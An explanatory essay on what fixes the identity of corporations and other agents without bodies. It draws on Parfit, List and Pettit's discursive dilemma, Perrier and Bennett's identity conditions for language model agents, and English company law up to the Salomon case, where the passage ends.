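# How law and institutions fix the identity of corporations and other agents without bodies

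## What it takes to be the same agent without a body

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a single holder of rights and duties. It owns property, signs contracts and is liable for harm in its own name, separately from its investors and employees. It has no body, and most people would still call it the same corporation if it sold every office and replaced every employee. Much the same is true of universities, churches, states and clubs. Philosophers and lawyers have both asked what fixes the identity of such organisations, meaning what makes each one a single thing distinct from others and what makes it the same thing years later.

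The question matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose solvent leaks from a factory into a river, and ten years later a prosecutor needs to know who did it and whether the culprit still exists. If a man opened a valve out of spite, she can answer both questions by looking to his body. His hand turned the valve, and the man the police find in another town is the culprit if he is the same living human being, whatever name he now uses. If the culprit is the company that ran the factory, she has no body to identify it by. The plant manager has retired, most of the shares have changed hands, and the firm has changed its name and sold the site. Courts can still usually answer both questions.

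Long before modern companies existed, lawyers were asking whether a group stays the same when its members change. A Collège de France lecture abstract describes how Alfenus Varus, a Roman jurist and consul in 39 BC, had to decide whether replacing a few judges on a jury made it a different jury and the trial a different trial. He drew on a division from Greek philosophy between three kinds of bodies: unitary ones, like a stone; ones whose parts hang together, like a ship; and ones whose parts are separate but which we still conceive as one body, like a people. A jury fits most naturally in the same class as a people, which plainly survives the death of some of its members. Eighteen centuries later the English jurist Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, wrote that all the past, present and future members of a corporation are one person in law, "a person that never dies", just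 as the Thames remains the same river while its parts change every instant. The comparison leaves open what a corporation has in place of a river's bed and course. A common answer is institutions, above all law.

### The same one, or one just like it

The word "same" covers two relations, which Parfit explained with billiard balls in *The unimportance of identity*. Two white balls may be exactly alike, and so qualitatively identical, without being one ball. If someone paints one of them red, it no longer looks the same, but it is numerically identical with the ball it was before, because it is still that ball. The prosecutor needs to establish numerical identity, since the polluter can still be fully liable for the leak after changing beyond recognition, and a competitor isn't liable just because it has the same machinery, the same products and a word-for-word copy of the polluter's constitution.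 Employees who complain that the firm "isn't the same company" since the founder left are talking about its character. Their complaint presupposes that the original company still exists and has changed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out for the parallel remark about people.

Questions about numerical identity arise both at a single time and across time. Synchronic identity concerns what belongs to the agent at a given moment and where it ends, such as whether the driver who spilled the solvent was acting as part of the company or as an outside contractor. Diachronic identity concerns what makes a later agent the same one as an earlier agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that these labels suggest two kinds of identity, when there is one relation and two kinds of situation in which to count things. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper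 on liability for AI agents, asks both questions about software.

An answer to the diachronic question often takes the form of a criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains as a set of non-trivial necessary and sufficient conditions for an earlier and a later stage to be stages of one continuing thing. A criterion is different from evidence. A court may rightly convict someone on a matching fingerprint, but the print is not what makes him the culprit, since he could have lost his fingers and still been the same person. The difference is harder to draw for companies. An entry in a public register might be evidence by which people recognise a company that exists independently of it, or it might be part of what makes the company that company.

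Any criterion of identity has to fit the logic of identity, including transitivity, which means that if x is y and y is z, then x is z. Some attractive criteria fail this requirement. Under one of them, a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if she remembers the earlier one's experiences. Suppose a middle-aged lawyer remembers paying a library fine as a student, but in old age she remembers her legal career and nothing of her youth. By the memory criterion, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman, which violates transitivity.

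Overlapping chains of memory solve that problem, but they do not help with fission, in which one agent becomes two. In the standard thought experiment, surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into two empty heads, and the people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, each inherit the original's memories and character. If inheriting someone's mind is enough to be that person, the original is both Lefty and Righty, so Lefty is Righty. But Lefty and Righty are two different people. More generally, a relation that one thing can have to two distinct later things is not sufficient for identity. A company that divides its factories, staff and customers evenly between two new firms raises the same problem for the view that a later firm is the earlier one if it carries on the same business.

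Philosophers have two main replies, and both have drawbacks. One is to add a no-rival clause, under which the later person is the original only if nobody else has inherited the same mind. Neither Lefty nor Righty then qualifies, so the original has ceased to exist, although he would have survived if the surgeons had destroyed half of his brain. The other reply is that two people were there all along, sharing a body until the operation separated them. If the no-rival clause applied to companies, a debtor could escape its debts by dividing itself, unless another rule transferred them. On the second view, a creditor who thought he had lent to one firm would turn out to have lent to two.

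Parfit (1987) thought that some questions about identity are empty, meaning that their different answers only describe the same course of events in different ways. Suppose a club meets for years and then stops, and some years later a few people, perhaps including former members, found a club with the same name and rules. He wrote that most of us would regard it as an empty question whether this is the same club or another one exactly like it. This fits what Parfit (1982) called the Complex View, on which a person's identity over time consists in other facts, such as continuities of memory, character and body, and so resembles the identity of ships or nations.

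But if the old club left £5,000 in the bank, or an unpaid bill for the hire of its hall, somebody must decide whether the new club may draw the money or has to pay the bill. The bank cannot act on the reply that the question of whether they are the same club is empty. Institutions settle such matters routinely, but it is much less clear whether they discover a fact about the club or create one. Much of the dispute over corporate identity depends on the answer.

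### Four conditions, and what is supposed to meet them

One compact statement of the view that institutions supply corporate identity comes from research on AI. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) examine language model agents, which are language models combined with instructions, memory and tools to carry out tasks. They doubt that such systems are agents in the normal sense, because the underlying model keeps no record from one call to the next and may answer the same prompt differently each time. They make this doubt precise with four identity conditions, which a thing must meet for anyone to pick it out as one particular thing and recognise it again later.

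The first is identifiability, which means there is a usable test for telling the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents. Perrier and Bennett require both well-formed criteria for what counts as the agent and a way to check whether a given thing meets them. They also want the agent to be causally distinguishable, so that an observer can separate its effects from those of its environment.

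Continuity means that the agent remains the same agent through a single uninterrupted period of activity. A little continuity is enough, and too much would be a defect, because on this account a system that cannot change is not an agent. Persistence means that the agent remains the same across interruptions, restarts or reorganisations. For software, that means from one instance (one running copy of a model, with its own context) to the next. Persistence also requires that a slight disturbance not dissolve the agent or turn it into something else. Consistency requires that the agent's descriptions, judgements and actions do not contradict one another. If an accurate description of the thing has to include both a predicate and its negation, it is hard to say what the description is about.

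Perrier and Bennett take these conditions to be necessary for agency but far from sufficient. They say that humans meet the conditions through the body together with the unity of the mind, while artificial agents that lack bodies, such as corporations, meet them "by way of stable institutional practices, such as the law". They make the claim about corporations in one sentence, citing the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit but giving no argument, and later repeat it for persistence alone. The brevity is understandable, since the paper uses corporations only as a contrast to language models. But the claim matters, because if institutions do for corporations what bodies do for people, they might do it for software too. It needs testing, and there are grounds for doubting it even before looking at cases.

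Two things fix a human's identity, a body and a unified mind, and they plausibly do different jobs. The body distinguishes a person from others and lets the police track him from town to town, while his unified mind keeps his beliefs and plans in some sort of order. Corporations have only institutional practice, which would have to do both jobs. It might be good at tracking a corporation but poor at keeping its beliefs and plans in order.

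Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century have held that a person's survival consists in some kind of psychological continuity. A minority hold that it consists in the survival of a body or organism, and they observe that in every actual case where we take someone to survive, a living organism survives. The body may therefore be an excellent test of a person's identity without being what that identity consists in. Law could likewise be either a test of a company's identity or what that identity consists in.

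A follow-up paper by the same researchers shows how easily the subject slides from numerical identity to similarity. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, turn the four conditions into scores and add a fifth, for how well an agent recovers after a disturbance. They define an agent's identity as those of its attributes $a_i$ for which

$$d(a_{i,t}, a_{i,t'}) \le \epsilon$$

at all the times $t$ and $t'$ under consideration, where $d$ measures the distance between two descriptions and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Two copies of an agent started from the same instructions may sit at distance zero and still be two, like the white billiard balls. Closeness within a tolerance is not transitive either, although the definition assumes an equivalence relation, which has to be. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that drifts by 0.08 in February and by another 0.08 in March, in the same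 direction, matches its predecessor each month and no longer matches the agent of January. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores identifiability and continuity by distance in a similar way. Such scores are useful for detecting drift. They would not help the prosecutor, who wants to know which firm to charge and has no interest in how closely it resembles its old self.

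### Agent, legal person, same one as before

Discussions of corporations often confuse three questions: whether something is an agent, whether it is a legal person, and whether it is the same one as before. A group agent is an organised group that has its own beliefs and aims and acts on them; List and Pettit have a theory of how that is possible. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Something can be one without being the other. A board of directors deliberates and decides, yet the law does not typically treat it as a person apart from its company. New Zealand law has treated the Whanganui River as a legal person since 2017, although the river is not a group agent.

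Whether something remains the same agent over time is a separate question from whether it is an agent or a legal person. Suppose a chess club registers as a company in its fiftieth year and becomes a legal person that day. Fifty years later, its members may celebrate the club's centenary, while a lawyer may date the company from its registration. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, draws similar distinctions. He makes agency only one of several conditions of personhood, notes that the law can count states and corporations as persons, and discusses embodiment and identity under separate headings.

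The claim about law looks stronger than it is if we don't keep the questions separate. Legal institutions trivially make corporations legal persons, because legal personality is a status that the law confers. It does not follow that they make corporations agents, or that they determine which of two later organisations is the same organisation as the earlier one.

Whether a collection stays the same over time also depends on what kind of collection it is. Pettit distinguishes a set from a group. A set changes with its members, so if one of the twelve people in a lift steps out, the remaining eleven are a different set. A group can remain the same when its members change, as an orchestra does when it replaces a violinist. The distinction establishes that a group can outlast its members but doesn't explain what makes it the same group. In *The Identity of Social Groups*, Fine (2020) looks for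 the explanation in metaphysics rather than law. He holds that groups and organisations are of the same general nature as material things, so replacing a violinist in an orchestra would raise the same kind of puzzle as replacing a plank in a ship. If he is right, the contrast between agents with bodies and agents without them is less fundamental than Perrier and Bennett suppose.

Their four conditions were written for software but can still serve as a checklist for organisations, though applying them this way extends the original work. Identifiability becomes a test of which people, assets and acts belong to the organisation. Continuity means remaining the same organisation through ordinary turnover, as employees leave, shareholders sell and directors finish their terms while the existing rules stay in force. Persistence means remaining the same organisation through reorganisation, which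 includes merger, division, closure followed by revival, and the adoption of a new constitution. The line between continuity and persistence is less clear than in software, where a session starts and stops at a definite moment. If shareholders vote out a company's entire board in one afternoon, the change is abrupt, but it counts as turnover because they acted under the existing rules.

For an organisation, consistency means agreement among its resolutions, public statements and conduct. Law's contribution is harder to see at first here than for the other three. A register can show that a company exists and who its directors are, but it does not stop those directors from adopting one policy in March and a contradictory one in April.

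## A committee of three: how a group comes to have a mind of its own

Most boards and councils keep their decisions fairly consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how in their book *Group Agency* (2011), which starts from a definition of agency that mentions neither bodies nor consciousness. As Pauer-Studer sets it out in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, an agent needs representational states (beliefs about how things are), motivational states (desires or preferences about how things should be), and a capacity to process these states and act on them. List and Pettit treat these requirements as necessary and jointly sufficient, so on their account even a simple robot can be an agent. List has since compared groups with AI systems.

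A parish council seems to fit the definition. It holds that the footbridge is unsafe, it wants children to have a safe route to school, and it hires an engineer. But its seven councillors have seven sets of beliefs and preferences, and the council can't act on all of them at once. It needs a procedure for combining them into a single set that is consistent enough to act on. The obvious procedure is to vote on each question and go with the majority. List and Pettit's central argument is that this can produce an inconsistent set even when every voter is consistent.

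### One set of votes, two verdicts

Suppose a farmer sues a factory owner over leaked solvent, and three judges hear the case. The law makes the owner liable if and only if he had a duty of care to the farmer and breached it. Judge A thinks the owner had a duty but took enough care to satisfy it. Judge B thinks he had no duty, though his conduct would have breached one. Judge C thinks he had a duty and breached it.

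| | There was a duty | It was breached | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's row is consistent, but in the bottom row the majority accepts both conditions for liability and still denies liability. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts and called it the doctrinal paradox. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, showed that it can arise in any group that uses its answers to some questions to answer others, and renamed it the discursive dilemma. It arises here because different majorities support the two conditions (A and C for the duty, B and C for the breach), and only C is in both.

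The court can avoid the contradiction in two obvious ways. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the owner wins by two votes to one. Under a premise-based procedure, they vote separately on the duty and the breach, and liability follows from those two results, so the owner loses. The judges hold the same views in both cases, so whether the owner wins depends entirely on which procedure the court follows.

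Neither procedure is plainly better. The conclusion-based one follows the majority's view of the outcome, but it leaves the court unable to explain its verdict. A majority of the judges would disagree with an opinion saying that there was no duty, and a majority would also disagree with one saying that there was no breach. The premise-based procedure gives the court reasons that it can publish and apply to the next farmer, but it produces a verdict that two of the three judges think is wrong. It also gives judges a motive to vote insincerely. If A cares more about the outcome than about the reasoning, she can vote that there was no duty, even though she believes there was one, and the owner will not be held liable.

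The premise-based procedure can also work against the person bringing the claim. Pettit gives the case of an appellant who is entitled to a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore want a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so a court that votes on the grounds will refuse the retrial.

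In another of Pettit's cases, every member opposes the group's decision. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee accepts two of these premises and rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has two votes out of three, so a chairperson who follows the premise-based procedure will announce that the company will forgo the rise. Pettit observes that when the chairperson announces this, no member intends the company to do it. The members form intentions to carry out the decision afterwards, because the company has made it.

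### Why a cleverer voting rule does not help

It is natural to suspect simple majority voting and look for a better rule. Requiring a two-thirds majority would not have helped the employees, since every premise had exactly that much support. Requiring unanimity would prevent contradictions, but Pettit points out that it would leave a group unable to decide many pressing questions. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2001), List and Pettit proved that the trouble is general. Their impossibility theorem concerns aggregation functions, which are rules that take in every member's judgments and give out the group's. It says that where the questions are connected in the way the judges' are, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

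- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of opinions the members might hold, as long as each member's own opinions are consistent and complete.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also consistent and complete, so that it takes a side on every question before it and never contradicts itself.
- Anonymity: every member's opinion has equal weight, so it makes no difference who holds which opinion.
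- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on what the members think about that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The proof is short for a court of three. Anonymity and systematicity mean that the court's answer on a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it, and that the same number gives the same answer for every proposition. Write $f(k)$ for the court's answer to a proposition that $k$ judges accept. In the table, two judges accept that there was a duty, and one accepts that there was no duty. Two accept that the duty was breached, and one accepts liability.

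If $f(2)$ is "accept", the court accepts the duty and the breach, so consistency requires it to accept liability. Only one judge accepts liability, so $f(1)$ must also be "accept". But one judge accepts that there was no duty, so the court must accept that too, and it contradicts itself. If $f(2)$ is instead "reject", the court rejects the duty, and since it must take a side, it accepts that there was no duty, which only one judge accepts. So $f(1)$ is again "accept", and the court finds the owner liable while denying the duty that liability requires. The court contradicts itself in either case, so no rule of this kind exists.

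The theorem is related to one by Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining people's rankings of options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions and always produce a coherent collective ranking. Groups can still make up their minds under both theorems, but they have to give up at least one of the conditions or the guarantee of coherence.

A group can avoid the impossibility by relaxing any one of the four conditions. It could give up anonymity and let one member decide everything, which guarantees consistency but leaves the group with only that member's opinions. It could relax collective rationality and leave some questions open, but it may have to act on those questions. It could also do without universal domain if its members' disagreements happened to follow a suitable pattern, though it can't count on that. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation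 Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that such a pattern removes the impossibility. Roughly, majority voting gives consistent results if the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The three judges cannot form such a line. C has to stand between A and B for the votes on the premises to divide properly, but then the vote on liability has a no on each side of a yes.

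List and Pettit therefore recommend relaxing systematicity, especially its requirement that each judgment be independent of the others. The premise-based procedure does this, because the court's view on liability no longer depends on what the judges think about liability. The group could also rank its propositions by priority and let earlier judgments settle later ones. If it also relaxes anonymity, it can divide the work, so that the engineers vote on whether the protection is effective and the accountants on whether the loss of pay is bearable. In all these arrangements, some propositions serve as reasons for others. List and Pettit say the group then "collectivizes" reason, meaning that it imposes consistency on its own judgments instead of leaving consistency to each member separately.

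### Votes from earlier years

A group can face the dilemma even if it never discusses premises and conclusions at the same meeting. Suppose that in 2019 the three judges rule that factory owners have a duty of care to farmers downstream, with A and C in the majority. In 2022 they rule that keeping solvent in unlined tanks would breach such a duty, with B and C in the majority. In 2025 a farmer sues an owner who kept solvent in unlined tanks. A and B, whose views have not changed, would both find for the owner, but the two earlier rulings commit the court to finding him liable.

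Pettit's own example is a political party. In March its members vote not to raise taxes, in June they vote to spend more on defence, and in September they decide whether to spend more on everything else. A different majority could support each of the three policies even though every member has a workable budget in mind. One member wants to spend more on defence and less on other things, another wants the reverse, and a third wants to spend more on both and raise taxes to pay for it. If the party can't borrow and decides each question by simple majority, it ends up with a programme that no government could carry out.

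He argues that any group with a purpose will eventually face such choices. To pursue its purpose, it has to make judgments about opportunities and means. These judgments accumulate, and eventually some of them determine what it ought to say about a new question. A group that ignored its earlier judgments could not pursue its purpose effectively, and neither its members nor outsiders would take it seriously. It may sometimes revoke a judgment, as courts sometimes overrule themselves, but if it did so whenever a majority disliked the consequences, nobody could rely on anything it said.

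This argument rests partly on an empirical claim about what members and outsiders will tolerate, and that claim is less secure than the theorem. Political parties have won elections on inconsistent programmes. Pettit allows for occasional lapses and even for groups that live with an inconsistency. He denies only that a group could be regularly inconsistent and still be an effective or credible agent. According to Shussett's encyclopedia entry *Group Agency*, the philosopher Frank Hindriks doubts that ordinary collective agency needs a procedure for forming rational judgments at all. If he is right, two friends who move a piano together act as a group without having to reconcile this week's decision with last month's. Pettit's claim is more plausible for groups that make promises and have to explain themselves.

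A group's consistency over time depends on memory. A person can usually remember what she concluded in 2019, but Pettit says that a group has no faculties of perception or memory of its own, though it can endorse what its members remember. While A, B and C are all on the bench, their memories might be enough. If all three have retired by 2025, their successors can follow the earlier rulings only because someone wrote them down and the court has a practice of consulting its records.

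Suppose that two courts have judges with exactly the same opinions and respect for precedent, but one court's records contain the rulings of 2019 and 2022, while the other court has never considered either question. In the same farmer's case, the first court will find the owner liable and the second may not, because the first court's commitments depend partly on its records and on a procedure that makes the records count. An institution is therefore part of what makes the group an agent with a settled view, in addition to any role it has in helping outsiders recognise the group. The institution does not have to be a legal one, and a reading group's practice of recording its decisions in a notebook and abiding by them is enough.

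This supports Perrier and Bennett's claim about corporations on consistency, the condition where it looked weakest. But it shows less about identity than it may seem to, because the 2019 ruling binds the 2025 court only if the same court made it. The judges could properly ignore a foreign court's ruling. Pettit comes close to this point in discussing the word "we". Members might know that a group called S accepts a premise, and that the premise entails some conclusion, without accepting the conclusion themselves. They are committed to it only if they also judge that "we are S". They cannot use a procedure for keeping judgments consistent to find out whether they are S, because they need to know whose earlier judgments they have inherited before they can apply it.

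### One set of people, two committees

Peter French, an American philosopher, gave an earlier account of corporate agency in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), which explains more fully when a decision belongs to the corporation. He argued that every corporation has a two-part structure, which he called a corporate internal decision structure. One part is an organisational chart that sets out positions and levels of authority. The other is a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's own, partly by the procedure people followed and partly by whether the decision fits established corporate policy. Suppose three executives of an oil company vote to join a uranium cartel. If they had the authority to decide and followed the proper procedure, and if joining carries out company policy, then the company joined for its own reasons, whatever each executive privately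 hoped to gain. If the three made the same agreement over dinner, without authority, it would be their private scheme.

French used the structure to show that a corporation can have intentions and so can be morally responsible. List and Pettit explain why a group needs such a structure, because without one its judgments may contradict one another. French's account also explains what makes the votes in the table the court's, which the voting examples take for granted. They are the court's votes only because A, B and C cast them as judges of that court.

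In *The Supreme Court and the Supreme Court Justices* (2004), Gabriel Uzquiano argues that a group is distinct from the people who belong to it. Suppose that the nine justices of the United States Supreme Court also make up a special committee on judicial ethics. The court and the committee have the same members, but they must be two groups, because the court can strike down a statute and the committee can't, and whoever set up the committee could abolish it without affecting the court. They can't both be identical with the nine people, since they would then be identical with each other, and there is no good reason to say that one of them is and the other isn't. The court also existed long before any of its present members joined it. The puzzle resembles an old one about a statue and the lump of clay it consists of, which occupy the same place but differ in what they could survive.

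The case is awkward for any attempt to find a group's boundaries by looking at its members. We can tell two people apart by their bodies, but inspecting the nine justices, however thoroughly, would not reveal how many groups they make up. The word "we" doesn't settle the matter either, because a justice who says "we decided against it" could mean either group unless she says in which capacity they met.

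Uzquiano's puzzle also affects the discursive dilemma. Suppose A, B and C make up both a court that uses the premise-based procedure and an ethics committee that uses the conclusion-based one, and both have to decide whether the factory owner was liable. Given the votes in the table, the court will say yes and the committee will say no. This is an ordinary disagreement if the court and the committee are two agents, but a contradiction if they are one. An observer therefore has to know how many groups there are before she can tell whether any of them is inconsistent, and she can learn the number only from the rules under which the three people met and the records they kept.

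### Whether group minds are a figure of speech

Many philosophers think that a group has beliefs only in a figurative sense, as when we call a market nervous. Anthony Quinton, whom Pettit discusses, held that talk of a group's attitudes is an indirect way of talking about its members' attitudes. When a newspaper reports that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions, it means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it. On this view, the class has no opinions beyond those of the workers.

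That reading makes sense for the newspaper report, but it does not fit the employees and their pay. Their company decided to give up the rise although every one of them was against it, so the company's judgment cannot be a summary of theirs. More complicated accounts of shared attitudes, which require members to be aware of one another's intentions, have the same difficulty. Pettit points out that people could be fully aware of one another and still follow a convention of counting each majority vote as the group's view, so the group could contradict itself from one month to the next.

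Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three ways of treating group agents as fictions and rejects them all. On the expressive view, talk of a group's agency is metaphorical. Against this, he argues in his earlier paper that an organised group acts on its representations and goals and revises them in the light of evidence, and he sees no good reason to dismiss this as mere appearance. A mind need not consist of inherently mental stuff, since brain tissue isn't inherently mental. The group isn't a puppet, because it forms its judgments internally, and those judgments have definite contents because its members state them in words. Shussett reports David Velleman's argument that people can use speech or writing, as well as thought, to commit themselves to act, which would allow a group to hold an intention in its minutes.

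Others see group agents as pragmatic fictions and think the agency really belongs to particular people, such as a spokesperson the members have authorised. The theorem provides a reply. If the spokesperson may say whatever she likes, the group has no view apart from hers. If she must report the majority's opinion on each question, she will sometimes have to announce a contradiction. To avoid both outcomes, she needs a procedure that connects the group's judgments with one another, which is what List and Pettit mean by a group having a mind of its own.

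The view that group agents are theoretical fictions, which a good theory of society could do without, is harder to answer. Spiegel (2026) defends a version of it in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*. She draws on the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human cooperation back to early humans who had to hunt together or starve. Hunters who settle on an antelope adjust their aims to one another and take up roles, but in her view the group is nothing more than these synchronised individuals. She thinks the same is true of Facebook or Russia, though they are much more complicated. Treating a group as a single agent may shorten an explanation, but this is only a convenience. Similarly, the gas laws are simpler to use than a description of every particle, but physicists can still derive them from the behaviour of particles.

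The gas comparison supports her less than she thinks. The derivation explained what temperature is, and physicists did not conclude that gases have none. Similarly, explaining every decision of a court by the behaviour of its judges and clerks might explain how the court decides without showing that it doesn't. Pettit would welcome such an explanation, since he holds that exactly duplicating the members, their relations and their willingness to follow certain procedures would also duplicate every judgment and intention of the group. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, likewise says that group agency has individualistic foundations.

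Spiegel's criticism of the argument from the theorem is stronger. The theorem shows that no rule of a certain sort exists. She says List and Pettit conclude from this that a group must have a mind of its own, when they could have concluded that the attempt to form a collective view had failed, or that the group should relax one of the conditions. She is right that an impossibility proof can't establish that anything exists. It does show that if a group keeps its judgments consistent, it can't be doing so by copying its members' opinions question by question. We have to observe a particular group to learn whether it manages this, and whether managing it is enough for agency depends on accepting List and Pettit's definition. Insincere voting strengthens her doubt. If A voted against the duty only to protect the owner, an observer has to look at A to understand the verdict, and the court's official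 reasons explain very little.

She also rejects the argument that group agents must exist because someone has to answer for what groups do. When the American consumer protection authority fined Facebook about five billion dollars over its handling of users' data, the cost, in her view, fell on individuals, possibly including an employee who knew nothing about it and lost her job when profits fell. This is a serious complaint about fining companies, but it doesn't show that the fine had no target separate from those individuals. A fine on a father also leaves his children worse off, even though he is the one being fined.

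To explain how a group stays the same over time, Spiegel's account needs what it is meant to replace. She holds that group behaviour begins with at least one unanimous intention, each person's wish to be a member of this group. When all the original members have gone, their successors must also wish to be members of this group, and not merely of one very like it. Listing synchronised individuals does not explain what makes it the same group that they all have in mind. She could reasonably answer that they follow the same records and accept the same line of appointments, but then the institution would determine whether the group is the same, as it does for List and Pettit.

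### Whether a procedure is enough

Pauer-Studer accepts that groups can be agents but objects to List and Pettit's account of what makes them so. In her view, it describes only the mechanism that produces behaviour. A robot's program turns inputs into movements, and we can judge it only by whether it works, whereas an agent can also ask whether it has good reason to pursue an aim. She grants that List and Pettit later require group agents to reason, recognise obligations and answer for what they do. But she objects that they add these abilities to a definition that did not allow for them, and never explain how the two fit together.

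Her alternative is a constitutive account, which holds that certain standards are part of what it is to be an agent. She takes from Velleman the idea that agents aim to do what makes sense to them, and adds that what makes sense depends on who they are. For a group, this depends on its constitution, which settles whether it is a university, a church or a cartel and gives its members a standard for judging its conduct. A firm that professes respect for workers' rights and moves production to a country that doesn't protect them acts unintelligibly by its own standards, though the same move would make sense for a firm openly devoted to profit alone. She also cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose accounting and consulting branches competed so harshly that the firm worked against its own success.

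Pettit has a partial reply in the distinction he drew in 2003 between an intentional subject and a person. An animal can have consistent beliefs without being answerable for them. A person avows her beliefs and accepts criticism when she fails to live up to them, and Pettit thinks that organised groups do this too. A party that promised lower taxes and more spending on everything would deserve to be accused of breaking its word, but the public would not if opinion polls showed that it wanted both. The philosopher Carol Rovane requires more of a group agent than List and Pettit do. According to Shussett, she thinks a true group agent must be able to criticise itself and deliberate from its own point of view.

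Pauer-Studer's account explains better than theirs why a group should use one procedure and not another. A court has to give reasons, which counts in favour of voting on premises, while a club choosing where to hold its dinner can vote directly on the place. But the "normative identity" she finds in a group's constitution is closer to the group's character than to its numerical identity, since two universities could have the same normative identity.

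She is more convincing when she says that a group must already exist as an agent before it can choose a procedure. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, describes the same difficulty as a bootstrapping puzzle. On Pettit's theory, a collection of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how they could do that together unless they were already an agent. The difficulty is less serious if someone other than the group can take this step. A and B might each agree, as individuals, to follow rules that C has drafted. A legislature can set a court's decision procedure before it has appointed any judges. The founders of a company usually take its constitution from a standard form that strangers wrote years earlier.

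## A registered company: how law says what it is and what it did

Founders have little to write themselves because the law provides a standard form. Suppose Ada and Ruth Pell, sisters who make paint stripper in an English workshop, decide in 2012 to turn their business into a company. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, one or more people can form a company for any lawful purpose by putting their names to a memorandum of association and following the registration rules. The memorandum is a short statement that they wish to form a company and agree to become its members. The sisters send it to the registrar of companies with their application, and the registrar issues a certificate of incorporation for Pell Coatings Ltd.

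In 2022 one of the company's drivers spills solvent on a farm, and the farmer wants to sue. By then the company has changed its name to Brightstrip Ltd, and the sisters have sold their shares to strangers, who have appointed new directors. The farmer can still sue the company because of several legal devices that date from the filing.

### From the filing to the lawsuit

The memorandum identifies the first members, but the company does not have to be formed again when its membership changes. This is because, under the Act's part on *Company formation*, the people who signed the memorandum, together with anyone who may "from time to time" become a member, are a body corporate from the date of incorporation. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, registration creates a legal person separate from its owners and managers.

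The registrar must also give every company a number, under the part on *The registrar of companies*. Names are less reliable. The *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856* already barred a new company from taking an existing company's name, or one close enough to deceive, but companies can change their names. Under the part on *A company's name*, a change does not affect the company's rights or obligations or invalidate proceedings against it, so Pell Coatings could not escape a debt by becoming Brightstrip. The registrar can also change companies' numbers when adopting a new format, so the farmer relies on the unbroken record that connects old names and numbers to new ones.

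A company's registration is harder to dispute than a fingerprint match. Under the chapter on *Registration and its effect*, the certificate is conclusive evidence that the founders met the registration requirements and that the company is duly registered. If Ruth filled in a form wrongly in 2012, nobody can use her mistake ten years later to argue that the company was never properly registered.

To start proceedings, the farmer needs an address to send the papers to, and every company has a registered office for this purpose. The Insolvency Service's *Incorporation of a company* explains that it must be a place where the company can receive notices. It need not be where the company trades, and it may be the office of the company's accountants or solicitors. The company can move it by notifying the registrar. The farmer can therefore reach Brightstrip at its registered office, but the office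 doesn't determine where the company is in the way that a body determines where a person is.

If the farmer wins, Brightstrip will pay him from property it holds in its own name. If the sisters had owned the tanks and vans together instead, they would have had to transfer shares in them whenever a co-owner joined or left. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice Marshall thought that corporations existed largely to avoid the "perpetual conveyances" needed to pass property from hand to hand. He linked this advantage to perpetual succession, by which the law treats a series of people as the same and lets them act as one individual. English companies that registered under the 1856 Act gained perpetual succession, a common seal and the power to hold land.

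Marshall's case arose because two sets of people claimed to govern one college. The Crown had chartered Dartmouth in 1769, with trustees who filled their own vacancies. Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* that the trustees were allied with the Federalist Party, and that the party's opponents set out to gain control of the college after winning New Hampshire's elections in 1816. The legislature enlarged the board to twenty-one, had the state's executive appoint the new members and added a board of overseers. According to the record of the United States Supreme Court's *Trustees Of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, the old trustees sued for two books of records, the original charter, the common seal and four account books. Whoever had these could most easily show that they spoke for the college.

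The old trustees won because Marshall held that the charter was a contract and that the federal Constitution prevented the state from impairing it. In his view, new trustees could keep replacing old ones under the charter without changing the institution the founders had arranged, but the state's appointees took office under a new system of government that the founders had never agreed to.

### The bootmaker and his company

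The sisters sold their shares before the spill, but even if they had kept them, the farmer could not have made them pay for the damage. The leading authority is the case of Aron Salomon, a bootmaker whose sons worked for him and pressed him for a stake in the business. In 1892 he sold the business to a company whose members were himself, his wife, a daughter and four sons, because the Companies Act of 1862 required at least seven members.

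The price was over £39,000, which reflected what Lord Macnaghten later called the "sanguine expectations of a fond owner". Salomon received about £1,000 in cash, 20,000 shares of £1 each and £10,000 in debentures, which are a company's acknowledgements of a debt. These debentures were secured on the company's assets. The rest of the price paid off the old business's debts. Each of his six relatives held one share.

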